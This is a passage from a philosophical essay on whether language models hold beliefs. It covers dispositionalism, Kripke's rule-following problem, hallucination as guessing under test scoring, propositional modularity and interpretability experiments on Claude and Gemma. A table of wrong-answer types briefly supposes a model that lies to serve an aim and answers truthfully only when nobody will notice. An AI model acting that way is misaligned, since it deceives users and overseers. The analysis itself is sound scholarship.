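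This experiment separates the three views more clearly than most. The marked section of the prompt works much like Fodor's belief box, since the model tends to treat any sentence placed there as true. The sentence is plainly a common cause of the model's answers, because the model would be unlikely to give them without it. The case therefore comes close to what representationalists and defenders of the intermediate view look for, although the sentence is stored in the prompt, not in the weights. Dispositionalists have more reason to hesitate to attribute belief, because the model gives up the fact too easily. The weights themselves provide a general readiness to believe, which is closer to Audi's disposition to believe than to a belief about any particular fact.

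The result is good evidence against the suggestion that a network could only learn facts one at a time, though it does not settle which view is right. After enough examples, the model had learned something general about how to treat a fact, which it could apply to new ones.

### Changing what a model says but not what it does

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found less spread from SDF than Slocum and colleagues did. One of the two kinds of training it compared used conversations in which speakers expressed liberal or conservative opinions. This training changed the models' answers to direct political questions and, to a lesser extent, to questions about their wider outlook. It also affected their behaviour on a task that measured gender bias.

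The other kind of training used artificial documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. It changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on other tasks.

This looks at first like a clear case of saying something without believing it. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe that all races are intellectually equal, a person has to live that way and not merely say so. He would presumably be just as reluctant to credit a model with a belief that affected only its direct answers. A representationalist could say that the models stored the new information but did not use it in the tasks. On the intermediate view, whatever caused the new answers had too narrow a range of effects.

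However, Chisholm's point that a belief's effects depend on desires suggests another interpretation. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write different oven code, because it cannot do the job properly otherwise. A model that has learned more about factory farming may have no reason to do a task differently unless it also cares about animals. Training on opinions could have changed what the models favoured, while training on documents changed only what they took to be true. To test this, researchers would need tasks where the new facts changed the right answer whatever the model cared about.

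## Whether dispositions can be mistaken

Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Two objections suggest that a dispositional theory cannot explain what makes this person wrong. One is that dispositions cannot be true or false. The other, which Saul Kripke raised in 1982, is that people are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions can't determine what the right answer is.

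### False beliefs without inner sentences

A disposition such as a glass's fragility is neither true nor false. Representationalists seem better able to explain mistaken beliefs, because an inner sentence could misdescribe the world much as a map can be wrong about where a river runs.

The objection depends partly on an ambiguity in the word "belief", which can mean either what a person believes or the person's state of believing it. What a person believes is a proposition, which can be true or false, and we call the state false only because the proposition is. So a dispositionalist has to explain what connects a pattern of dispositions to one proposition rather than another, but doesn't have to show that a disposition can be false.

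Frank Ramsey suggested a way to do this in 1927. He imagined a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar because such caterpillars have made it ill. Refusing them is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey was therefore willing to say that the chicken believes they are poisonous, and that its belief is true if they are. Philosophers now call this approach success semantics, and Stalnaker's definition of belief is a version of it. On this approach, a belief is false when the behaviour it supports would succeed only if the world were different.

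In Schwitzgebel's example, a robot nurse goes to a drawer to get pills for a client, but someone has secretly moved them. Going to the drawer would achieve the robot's aim only if the pills were still there. The robot therefore has a false belief* about where they are, whether or not it contains a sentence about them.

A single trip doesn't fully determine what the robot is wrong about, because the trip would also fail if the drawer were locked or the client had gone home. But the robot is also disposed to tell a colleague to look in the drawer, and to include the pills if asked to list the drawer's contents. That list would be wrong even if the client were at home and the drawer opened easily. For all this behaviour to succeed, the pills must be in the drawer. The robot also starts searching when it finds the drawer empty, which shows that it responds to its mistake as a mistake.

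The definition needs refining to cover only behaviour that succeeds because the world is as the believer takes it to be, and not by luck. If a colleague happened to be standing by the drawer with the pills in her hand, the trip would succeed even though the belief* was false.

It is also harder to apply to beliefs that people mostly express in words, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena. Saying so succeeds only if he did die there, but this assumes that the speaker wants to tell the truth and that the words already have their meaning. A language model does almost nothing but produce words, so we need to know what gives words their meaning.

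### Plus and quus

Kripke's objection concerns exactly this. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, he supposes that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

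Every addition she has ever done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants her perfect access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and does not question her arithmetic. He challenges her to find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus. If there is no such fact, there is also no fact about whether she believes something about plus or about quus.

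She was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked, which seems an obvious answer to the sceptic. But some numbers are so large that she would die before taking them in. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, where she has no disposition to give any answer. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on a planet near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it arrived. But Paul Boghossian pointed out that it would still be the same sort of glass if it got there. A person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers, and what someone with such a brain would say is hardly one of her present dispositions.

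The difficulty about error is more important for a theory of belief. The encyclopedia imagines Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. According to the simplest dispositional theory, what Smith means by "+" is whichever function gives the answers that Smith is disposed to give. If d(x, y) is the answer Smith is disposed to give, then:

correct answer, given what Smith means = d(x, y) = Smith's answer

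So Smith could never be wrong, because Smith would mean addition without carrying and 28 would be the right result. Yet Smith seems to be trying to add and doing it badly.

### The appeal to ideal conditions

A natural reply is to count only the dispositions people have in good conditions, just as we ignore the packing material when we judge whether a glass is fragile. In Jared Warren's detailed 2020 version, a person means addition by "+" if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, they are stably disposed to respond with the sum. A situation is normal if the person is clear-headed, not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover. The disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to correct sums approaches zero as the person answers more questions.

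Critics say this kind of reply is circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the argument as a dilemma. The dispositionalist might describe the ideal conditions in purely physical terms, for instance by giving the person much more brain matter. But nobody knows what she would then say, and she might go mad. Alternatively, the dispositionalist might specify that she can carry out her intentions for the "+" sign. She would then give the sum if she intended to add, but whether she intends to add or to "quadd" is what the theory was supposed to explain.

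The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar objection to Warren. A clear-headed person who always gave the sum might mean some quus-like function, and so be answering incorrectly. To rule this out, Warren would seem to need a further condition that the person means addition.

The critic demands too much of Warren, who proposes that meaning addition consists in having the clear-headed disposition. If he is right, nobody could have that disposition and mean quus, so he doesn't have to rule that out. The critic can reject the proposal, but needs a reason other than the assumption that meaning is something more than the disposition.

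Smith poses a harder problem for Warren, because Smith forgets to carry even when sober and well rested. The best response is to look at more than Smith's answers to sums. Suppose that Smith would count two heaps of 19 marbles, find 38 and take back the answer 28. Smith's dispositions as a whole would then fit addition better than addition without carrying. Kripke's sceptic would say that by "count" Smith may have meant some deviant procedure, "quount", and would reinterpret any further evidence in the same way. But if Smith would never take back 28, whatever the result of counting the marbles, it would no longer be clear that Smith meant addition, so it is not a defect in the theory if it does not imply that Smith did.

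David Lewis thought that what people mean depends partly on which candidate meanings are objectively more natural. On his view, addition is a more natural function than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra "otherwise", so addition is the better candidate when people's behaviour fits both. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions.

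How much this matters depends on what a dispositionalist wants to explain. Stalnaker hoped to say in other terms what gives beliefs their content, so Kripke's argument applies directly to him. Schwitzgebel's original account starts with a proposition and describes what it takes to believe it. He can say that Smith falsely believes that 19 plus 19 is 28 without defining what it is to mean "plus". But he has more recently suggested that philosophers could eliminate all the cognitive terms from his account, which would bring the problem back.

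### Whether representationalists escape

An inner symbol for addition, which a representationalist might posit, doesn't by itself defeat the sceptic, because something has to make the symbol stand for plus and not for quus. Storing a rule for using the symbol doesn't help, because the rule consists of more symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret just as he reinterpreted "count".

Boghossian observed that Kripke's argument threatens two popular theories of how inner representations get their content, one based on a symbol's causal connections with things in the world and the other on its role in reasoning. Fodor worked on a different form of the same problem. Suppose horses cause a certain mental symbol, but cows sometimes cause it too on dark nights. If the symbol means whatever is disposed to cause it, it means "horse, or cow on a dark night", and the person who takes a cow for a horse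 has made no mistake.

Fodor's solution was that one connection depends on the other. Cows cause the symbol only because horses do, but horses would still cause it if cows did not. Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed instead to function, meaning roughly what learning or evolution selected the symbol to indicate. These proposals are controversial, but a dispositionalist could borrow either. For example, Smith's habit of saying 28 might depend on having learned to add, while the ability to add does not depend on the habit. The possibility of error is therefore no reason to prefer representationalism.

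The intermediate view does better in some cases. If one mechanism produces all of Smith's sums and tiredness occasionally disrupts it, we have good reason to treat the disrupted answers as errors. But if the mechanism itself leaves out the carrying, finding it won't show whether Smith is adding badly or doing something else well. Kripke said much the same about calculating machines. What counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do, which its behaviour alone does not settle. The question is more complicated for a language model because developers train it first to predict text and later to give good answers.

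### Five kinds of wrong answer

Suppose that a chatbot outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The sentence is false, but that does not show that the chatbot has a false belief. It might have been guessing, or have made a slip that it would correct at once. It might be lying. Or it might have correctly predicted what people write, since many people do think that Sydney is the capital. Dispositions in other situations would help to distinguish these cases:

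| | In new conversations | When someone asks it to check | When another task depends on the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Nearly always Sydney | Keeps to Sydney until it meets good evidence | Sends a new ambassador to Sydney |
| Guess | Sydney, Canberra or Melbourne | Admits that it does not know | Has no settled answer |
| Slip | Nearly always Canberra | Corrects itself | Uses Canberra |
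| Lie | Sydney if deceiving the user would serve some aim | Keeps to Sydney while it has that aim | Uses Canberra if nobody will notice |
| Prediction of what people write | Depends on who seems to be writing | Continues in the same writer's voice | Depends on who seems to be writing |

The line between a guess and a false belief is a matter of degree. *Are language models rational?* proposes measuring how strongly a model believes P by asking whether P is the case and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

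strength of belief in P = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.2 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.2 to changing the subject, the result is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A result near 0.5 would suggest a guess. According to the paper, this measure would fail for a model that had learned to lie, because its replies would differ from its beliefs. In a network that had only learned to predict text, the measure might show no more than how people usually answer the question.

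A dispositionalist can't identify a lie from answers to direct questions alone. The evidence has to come from situations where lying would serve no purpose, or where the model acts on the truth without saying it. A truth probe on the activations may help a representationalist, but it is not enough without the behavioural evidence.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a clear example of guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had held a false belief about the date, it should have given the same one each time.

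Kalai and colleagues argued that training to predict text makes some errors of this kind almost unavoidable. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20 per cent of the birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests give it no reason to. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with any chance of being right will therefore score better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggested telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, then:

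expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for giving an answer is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the confidence threshold t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure will score higher on average if it responds "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same criticism of ordinary grading when it introduced a test called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 factual questions. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

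wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, and shows how often it answers wrongly when it could have declined.

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 per cent on the version of the test that the firm launched in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. In September, before the test changed, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a large improvement in OpenAI's models, from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

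A model can have a high rate even if only a minority of its answers are wrong, and a model with a low rate may still answer often. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a rate of 11 per cent and an overall score of 54, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. These figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the rest.

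Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but it must also include some false beliefs. A model that was sure of a wrong answer would have no reason to decline the question, and the test would count its answer the same as a guess. Asking each question several times would help distinguish false beliefs from guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to have far more false beliefs than Gemini 4 Argon, so the gap is probably due more to when each model is disposed to answer.

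### Signals for familiar names

That disposition has a partly known basis. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues examined two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, while the models processed the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features. Some features were active when the model could answer questions about the name, and others when it could not.

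When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat version of the model declined to answer questions about things it knew, and when they strengthened a "known" feature, it made up details about things it did not know. The researchers had found these features using versions of the models that had not yet been trained for conversation, so part of the mechanism for declining had apparently developed before that training.

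Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declined such questions by default, but recognising a name suppressed this response. When they asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining, although it evidently could not recall any of his papers.

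This suggests that the model was guessing and did not have a settled false belief about who wrote the paper. An answer given while a model's "unknown" features were highly active would be stronger evidence of a guess. But these features concern the person or thing in the question, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact. Researchers would still need to ask about that fact repeatedly to see whether the model has a stable answer.

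### Whether truth is a standard for a network

Some philosophers think that networks cannot have even false beliefs, because nothing about a network makes truth the standard for its states. *Are language models rational?* develops this argument for a network that has only learned to predict text. The network may represent the world, but its representations serve to help it predict the next token. A simple but false picture of the world would serve that purpose perfectly well if it produced better predictions than a true one. A belief, by contrast, is defective whenever it is false, so on this argument the network's representations are not beliefs.

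The paper replies that most models people use have had further training. If human raters reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true. A model's states could also acquire this function through a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or through training on text that developers chose because it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

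Raters can reward only what they think is true, as the paper acknowledges. Training that rewards high scores on ordinary tests also rewards lucky guesses, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Truth is therefore only one of the standards that shape the model's answers. But people also form beliefs because they find them comforting or because their friends hold them, and those beliefs are still defective if they are false.

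Hernandez Flowerman concludes more generally that if belief has any norm, even one that follows trivially from the concept of belief, then language models cannot have beliefs because of how they are built. Kripke similarly objected that dispositions determine what someone will say, not what they ought to say. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, philosophers have reached little consensus on whether meaning or content is normative, so normativity is an uncertain basis for denying that networks have beliefs.

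A dispositionalist can also accept that truth is the standard for belief and look for that standard in how a system corrects itself. Suppose a chatbot has answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Users then show it an official Australian map and a survey in which most people said Sydney. If the map makes it change its answer and the survey does not, it is disposed to correct its answers by the facts about Australia. A network that was only predicting what people write would have more reason to change its answer if most people in the survey had given a different one.

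## Whether a particular belief can cause a particular output

A chatbot that says the capital of Australia is Sydney may switch to "Canberra" when a user shows it a map, and keep giving that answer for the rest of the conversation. A natural explanation is that it now believes Canberra is the capital. That belief seems to be a specific cause of the answer, since the chatbot's beliefs about kangaroos have nothing to do with it. Critics of dispositionalism doubt that a disposition can be a cause of this kind. According to an argument from 1990, some neural networks may have no beliefs at all, because nothing inside them corresponds to one belief rather than another.

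### A dilemma about causes

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask dispositionalists what causes a believer's behaviour. If beliefs are dispositions and dispositions cause nothing, then beliefs cause nothing. Schwitzgebel could hardly accept this, because his account includes dispositions to draw conclusions, and drawing a conclusion is a causal process. For example, believing P and that if P then Q causes a person to believe Q.

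A dispositionalist could instead say that the categorical basis of the disposition is the cause. In a person, the basis might be a neural state. But neuroscientists have not found a type of brain state for each belief, so the basis of believing that Canberra is the capital would be a very long list of alternative neural states. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to see how such a list could make believers' behaviour predictable. The basis might instead be psychological, in which case they think it would consist of mental representations. A dispositionalist who accepted this would be attributing the effects of beliefs to representations, and the dispute with representationalists would start to look like a disagreement about words.

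They add that no disposition causes anything by itself. Just as a fragile glass breaks only when something strikes it, a disposition to act needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a stored representation also does nothing until something activates it, and a question like "What is the capital of Australia?" can trigger a chatbot's disposition to answer.

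Schwitzgebel has avoided taking sides on whether dispositions are causes. In 2023 he told a reader of his blog that his view allows dispositions to cause their manifestations, but that he didn't want to rely on this in case the right theory of dispositions implies otherwise. In his original paper he was willing to identify a belief with its basis, as long as the two always occur together under the laws of nature. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that no neural state will meet this condition. Trina and Jordan illustrate why, since they have the same dispositions but different architectures.

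Everyday language seems to support the critics. Frances Egan pointed out in 1995 that we say a woman gave up smoking because she believed it was harming her, just as we say a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Anyone who thinks that only the second "because" introduces a cause has to explain the difference. In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Bantegnie, himself a dispositionalist, finds this objection weak.

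Ryle pointed out that a glass may break because a stone hit it and also because it was brittle. Both explanations are true, and the second cites a disposition. So an explanation such as "because she believed it was harming her" can be true even if the belief is a disposition and not a cause in the way the stone is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum partly agree, since they accept that a person's conscientiousness helps to explain why they have no credit card debt. But they think that beliefs, unlike conscientiousness, are part of the mechanism that produces behaviour.

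### Explaining by ensuring a cause

Around 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave a more exact account of how a property can explain an event without directly producing it. In their example, water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. One fast-moving molecule broke a bond in the glass, and the crack spread from there. It is still correct to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. If that molecule had missed, another would have broken the glass, because boiling water is almost certain to contain molecules that move fast enough. Jackson and Pettit compared the boiling to a computer program, which ensures that the right electrical events occur without being one of them. They called this kind of explanation "program explanation".

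A dispositionalist can use this account while agreeing that a network's weights and activations cause its outputs. The belief that Paris is the capital of France explains the output "Paris" because any network with that pattern of dispositions must contain something that would cause that output, though what it contains can vary from network to network. This variation doesn't prevent prediction, just as we can predict what boiling water will do to an egg even though the water's molecules can be arranged in countless ways. The same account covers inference, since believing P and believing that if P then Q ensures that something in a normal believer will produce the belief that Q.

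Explaining an output by a belief is informative because a belief is a much wider pattern than a disposition to produce that one output. Explaining why a network output "Paris" by its disposition to output "Paris" seems as empty as the explanation given by a doctor in one of Molière's plays, who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But if someone learns that a chatbot output "Paris" because it believes that Paris is the capital of France, and not because of an earlier instruction to answer every question that way, they can also predict that it will direct a visitor to the French parliament to Paris. The explanation is also fairly specific, since believing that Paris has a river does not explain the output. A network could believe this without containing anything that would make it name Paris as the capital.

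Program explanation does not make beliefs causes in the strictest sense, because a belief can ensure that there is a cause without being one. Jackson himself had argued in 1982, with Elizabeth Prior and Robert Pargetter, that dispositions have no causal effects because their bases cause everything. Program explanation does show that a dispositionalist can keep everyday explanations without claiming that beliefs are causes in this sense. It works less well where two beliefs would each have been enough to produce the same result, and these cases are central to the argument from 1990.

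### Propositional modularity

William Ramsey, who later attacked the idea of tacit representation, developed this argument with Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. But he might have reached this conclusion by thinking only about the train, even though he had long believed that the hotel was closed.

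According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense allows that one of Clouseau's two beliefs led him to the conclusion while the other played no part. Jackson and Pettit's account does not easily capture this possibility. Each belief ensured that something would lead him to the conclusion, so each seems to explain it equally well.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumption that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, and that one can act as a cause while another remains idle. They think people also rely on this assumption when talking about forgetting. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. He could not have had that belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators, but once he has that background, he can gain or lose the belief separately.

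### A network that judges sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues then described a kind of neural network that does not seem to have separate states of this sort. Their example was tiny. It had 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. A string of sixteen 0s and 1s represented each sentence, with the first eight digits for the animal and the rest for what the sentence said about it. "Dogs have fur", for instance, was 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". If every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had

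16 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 68 weights

and five further numbers, called biases, which raise or lower the sums that the units compute.

The network was trained on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false), so it had done more than memorise the training sentences.

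Psychologists had earlier modelled memory with "semantic networks", diagrams in which each sentence has its own node. Deleting a node removes only its sentence, and a researcher can check whether a search through the diagram reached a particular node. The trained network had no separate part for each sentence. Many of its weights and all four middle units helped to judge every sentence, and each weight helped to encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a part in a given answer.

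They trained a second network on the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the extra sentence. Networks trained on other, slightly different lists would differ just as much. All of them could encode that dogs have fur, yet they would have nothing in common that a scientist could describe in terms of units and weights. But we ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a group about which we can generalise.

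Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning objects. Someone could apply the argument to language models and conclude that if these models also mix all their information together in shared weights, they have no beliefs, whatever is true of people.

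Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested in reply that the network's belief that dogs have fur might be its disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations in its middle units when it receives that sentence. This disposition lasts while the network is idle, as a standing belief should. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that it lasts, but objected that the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one cannot be causally active while the others are inactive.

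### Replies to the argument

The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence because they were trained separately. Two people who differ in one belief presumably also differ in a vast number of other brain connections, but this does not show that the belief has no distinct basis in either brain. A better experiment would change one answer in a single network while changing as little else as possible, which is roughly what Meng and colleagues did when they changed a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is.

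Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked the central inference in 1994. Ramsey and colleagues had moved from the claim that the same connections encode many pieces of information to the claim that none of these pieces can be active without the rest. Forster and Saidel presented a network as a counterexample. An even simpler case, with only two weights, shows how the inference can fail. Let the number a record the answer to one question and b the answer to another, and set the weights to

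w₁ = a + b and w₂ = a − b

The first question gives the network the inputs 1 and 1, and the second gives it 1 and −1. The outputs are

first question: w₁ + w₂ = 2a

second question: w₁ − w₂ = 2b

Both weights encode both answers, and the network uses both weights to answer each question. Yet changing b would alter both weights without affecting the answer to the first question. The information in b plays no part in that answer, even though it is not stored separately.

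In real networks, units do more than add, and facts that share weights can interfere with one another. But whether a network keeps its facts separate has to be investigated, because shared weights alone don't settle the question. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that finding a hidden separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument, and they challenged their critics to find one.

Andy Clark responded to the claim that networks with the same information have nothing else in common. Researchers had studied NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, by grouping its inputs according to how similar the resulting activations were. The main groups were vowels and consonants. Networks that began training with different random weights produced similar groups. Clark argued that scientists could describe what such networks share at the level of these groups, even if their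 weights looked unrelated. His reply is convincing about what happens while a network processes an input, but it does less to identify standing beliefs, because the activations disappear afterwards.

A dispositionalist can look for the common feature at a still higher level. Bantegnie suggests two tests of whether beliefs are real, in the sense of forming a natural category. We could check whether the many dispositions that make up a belief reliably occur together, or whether they have the same categorical basis in all believers. The networks that encode dogs' fur would fail the second test but could pass the first. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that these dispositions often do occur together in capable language models.

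Other dispositionalists reject propositional modularity itself. Owens (2014) holds that everyday talk about the mind serves to describe a person's dispositions as a whole, not to pick out inner states with particular causal roles. If this is right, finding that a brain or network has no separate part for each belief would not show that it has no beliefs.

The example of Henry's keys supports modularity less than it seems to. If he has forgotten that they are in the refrigerator, he has presumably also forgotten that they are in the kitchen, that they are cold and that there is something in the refrigerator he can't eat. So it isn't strictly true that he has forgotten nothing else. People count these as one loss because a single description covers them, and a dispositionalist can do the same.

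Clouseau is a harder case. A dispositionalist can consider what went through Clouseau's mind, what he would say if asked for his reasons, and whether he would doubt his conclusion if he heard that the trains were running again. These dispositions may show that he relied on his belief about the train. But if they favour neither belief, the dispositionalist has to say that there is no fact about which one he used. Representationalists can say that there is a fact but Clouseau has no access to it, which is closer to how people ordinarily think about hidden motives.

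### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge

Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists are the ones with a problem about causes, because they expect more precise answers than minds allow. He explains this "problem of causal specification" in *New Paper in Draft* (2023), the blog post that introduced his chapter.

Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. On the strong form of representationalism, there must be a fact about exactly which of her representations caused this. It might have been that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge, or that there is probably beer wherever her roommate usually puts it. She also relied on beliefs that the kitchen is in a certain direction and that its floor is safe to walk on, and each of these has as many versions. If all billion of her beliefs about the beer have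 their own representations, then some exact number of them caused her to get up, whether one, 37 or 814,406.

Suppose a friend says that Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd for someone with a brain scanner to correct the friend by saying she went because she believes there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door. He compares this case to the causes of the First World War, which historians can describe well in many ways, though no single sentence is exactly right.

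Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reduce the problem because they count only stored contents as beliefs. If Cynthia has stored four sentences about the beer instead of a billion, it is not absurd that one of them caused her to go to the kitchen. But the friend's explanation would then be strictly false unless it matched a stored sentence. They could say that it was close enough for ordinary purposes, which is similar to what Schwitzgebel says about all such explanations.

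A representationalist might instead suppose that Cynthia has one rich representation, like a labelled map of her kitchen, and that every sentence on the list is a simplified description of it. Schwitzgebel objects that this abandons the idea that a person who believes P has a representation with the content P. The map would also imply things that Cynthia might not believe. If it contained a triangle, the triangle's angles would add up to 180 degrees, but she might know no geometry. A map this detailed would also be too large for her working memory, and if only parts became active, we would again have to ask which parts.

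It is also unclear where the map would end. Cynthia knows that there is ketchup in the fridge, that the table near the fridge came from Ikea and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles to the west. If she has a separate map for each subject, the original problem returns. Overlapping maps have the same problem, with extra complications. If she has a single map of everything she knows, it is active whenever she thinks, so it no longer makes sense to say she retrieves one belief and leaves the others in storage.

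The point about working memory is weaker for a language model, which processes thousands of numbers for every token at every layer, but the rest of the argument applies to the model as well as to Cynthia. A model that recommends a train to Paris could be relying on the proposition that the French parliament is in Paris, that the parliament is in the capital, or that the parliament is near the Seine in central Paris. Jackson and Pettit's account handles such cases well, because several of these beliefs can each ensure that something causes the recommendation. The beliefs don't compete as explanations, just as "the water was boiling" and "the water was very hot" don't compete as explanations of why the flask cracked.

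A difference between Cynthia's case and Clouseau's limits what Schwitzgebel's argument shows. Cynthia's candidate beliefs are alternative descriptions of nearly the same state of affairs, while Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are unrelated. There is plausibly no exact answer about Cynthia but a fairly definite one about Clouseau. A representationalist could therefore give up the claim that closely related beliefs act separately and still hold that unrelated ones do. Dispositionalists could accept this weaker modularity as a discovery about how human minds work, while denying that it is part of what belief is.

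### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers can test for separate causes directly in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein treat causal efficacy as one of five conditions for mental representation, and argue that language models meet it because their outputs depend on their internal states in the right way. This condition is weaker than propositional modularity, because activations could cause a model's outputs even if no part of them corresponded to a single belief.

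In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing modularity. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". To investigate how, they used a method called circuit tracing, building a replacement model in which simpler components imitated the original model's MLPs. Only a few features of these components were active at a time, and the researchers could often tell what a feature stood for from the inputs that activated it. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely.

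A diagram of this kind is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. They suppressed the features for Texas and put in features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

Here it does make sense to ask whether a particular piece of information played a part in a network's answer, though Ramsey and colleagues had thought it did not. The experiment gives a partial answer. The representation of Texas made a difference, and replacing it had the effect one would expect from its content. But the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that did not go through Texas. So if Clouseau were a language model, the most accurate answer might be that he relied mostly on his belief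 about the train and a little on his belief about the hotel.

The experiment is limited evidence about belief. It changed activations, not weights, so it concerned an occurrent state, and the model would have answered "Austin" as usual the next time. The researchers also replaced something closer to the idea of Texas than to the belief that Dallas is in Texas. The model behaved as if it took Dallas to be in California, but also as if it had misread the sentence as being about Oakland. To tell which, the researchers would need to ask it more questions about Dallas while the change was in place.

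Circuit tracing is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. They corrected it separately for each prompt, but could not interpret the corrections. The method also did not explain how attention heads select which earlier tokens to carry information from.

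Other experiments come closer to whole propositions. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts stating, for example, that one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They found that the models marked each name and its matching place with related patterns of activation. By changing these patterns, they could make a model answer as if the two people had exchanged homes. This changed how the model paired people with places, not merely which places it represented. But these facts came from the prompt, so the experiments do not show that the weights store different facts separately. The evidence about weights comes mainly from fact editing, where a successful edit may override a fact without revealing how the model stored it.

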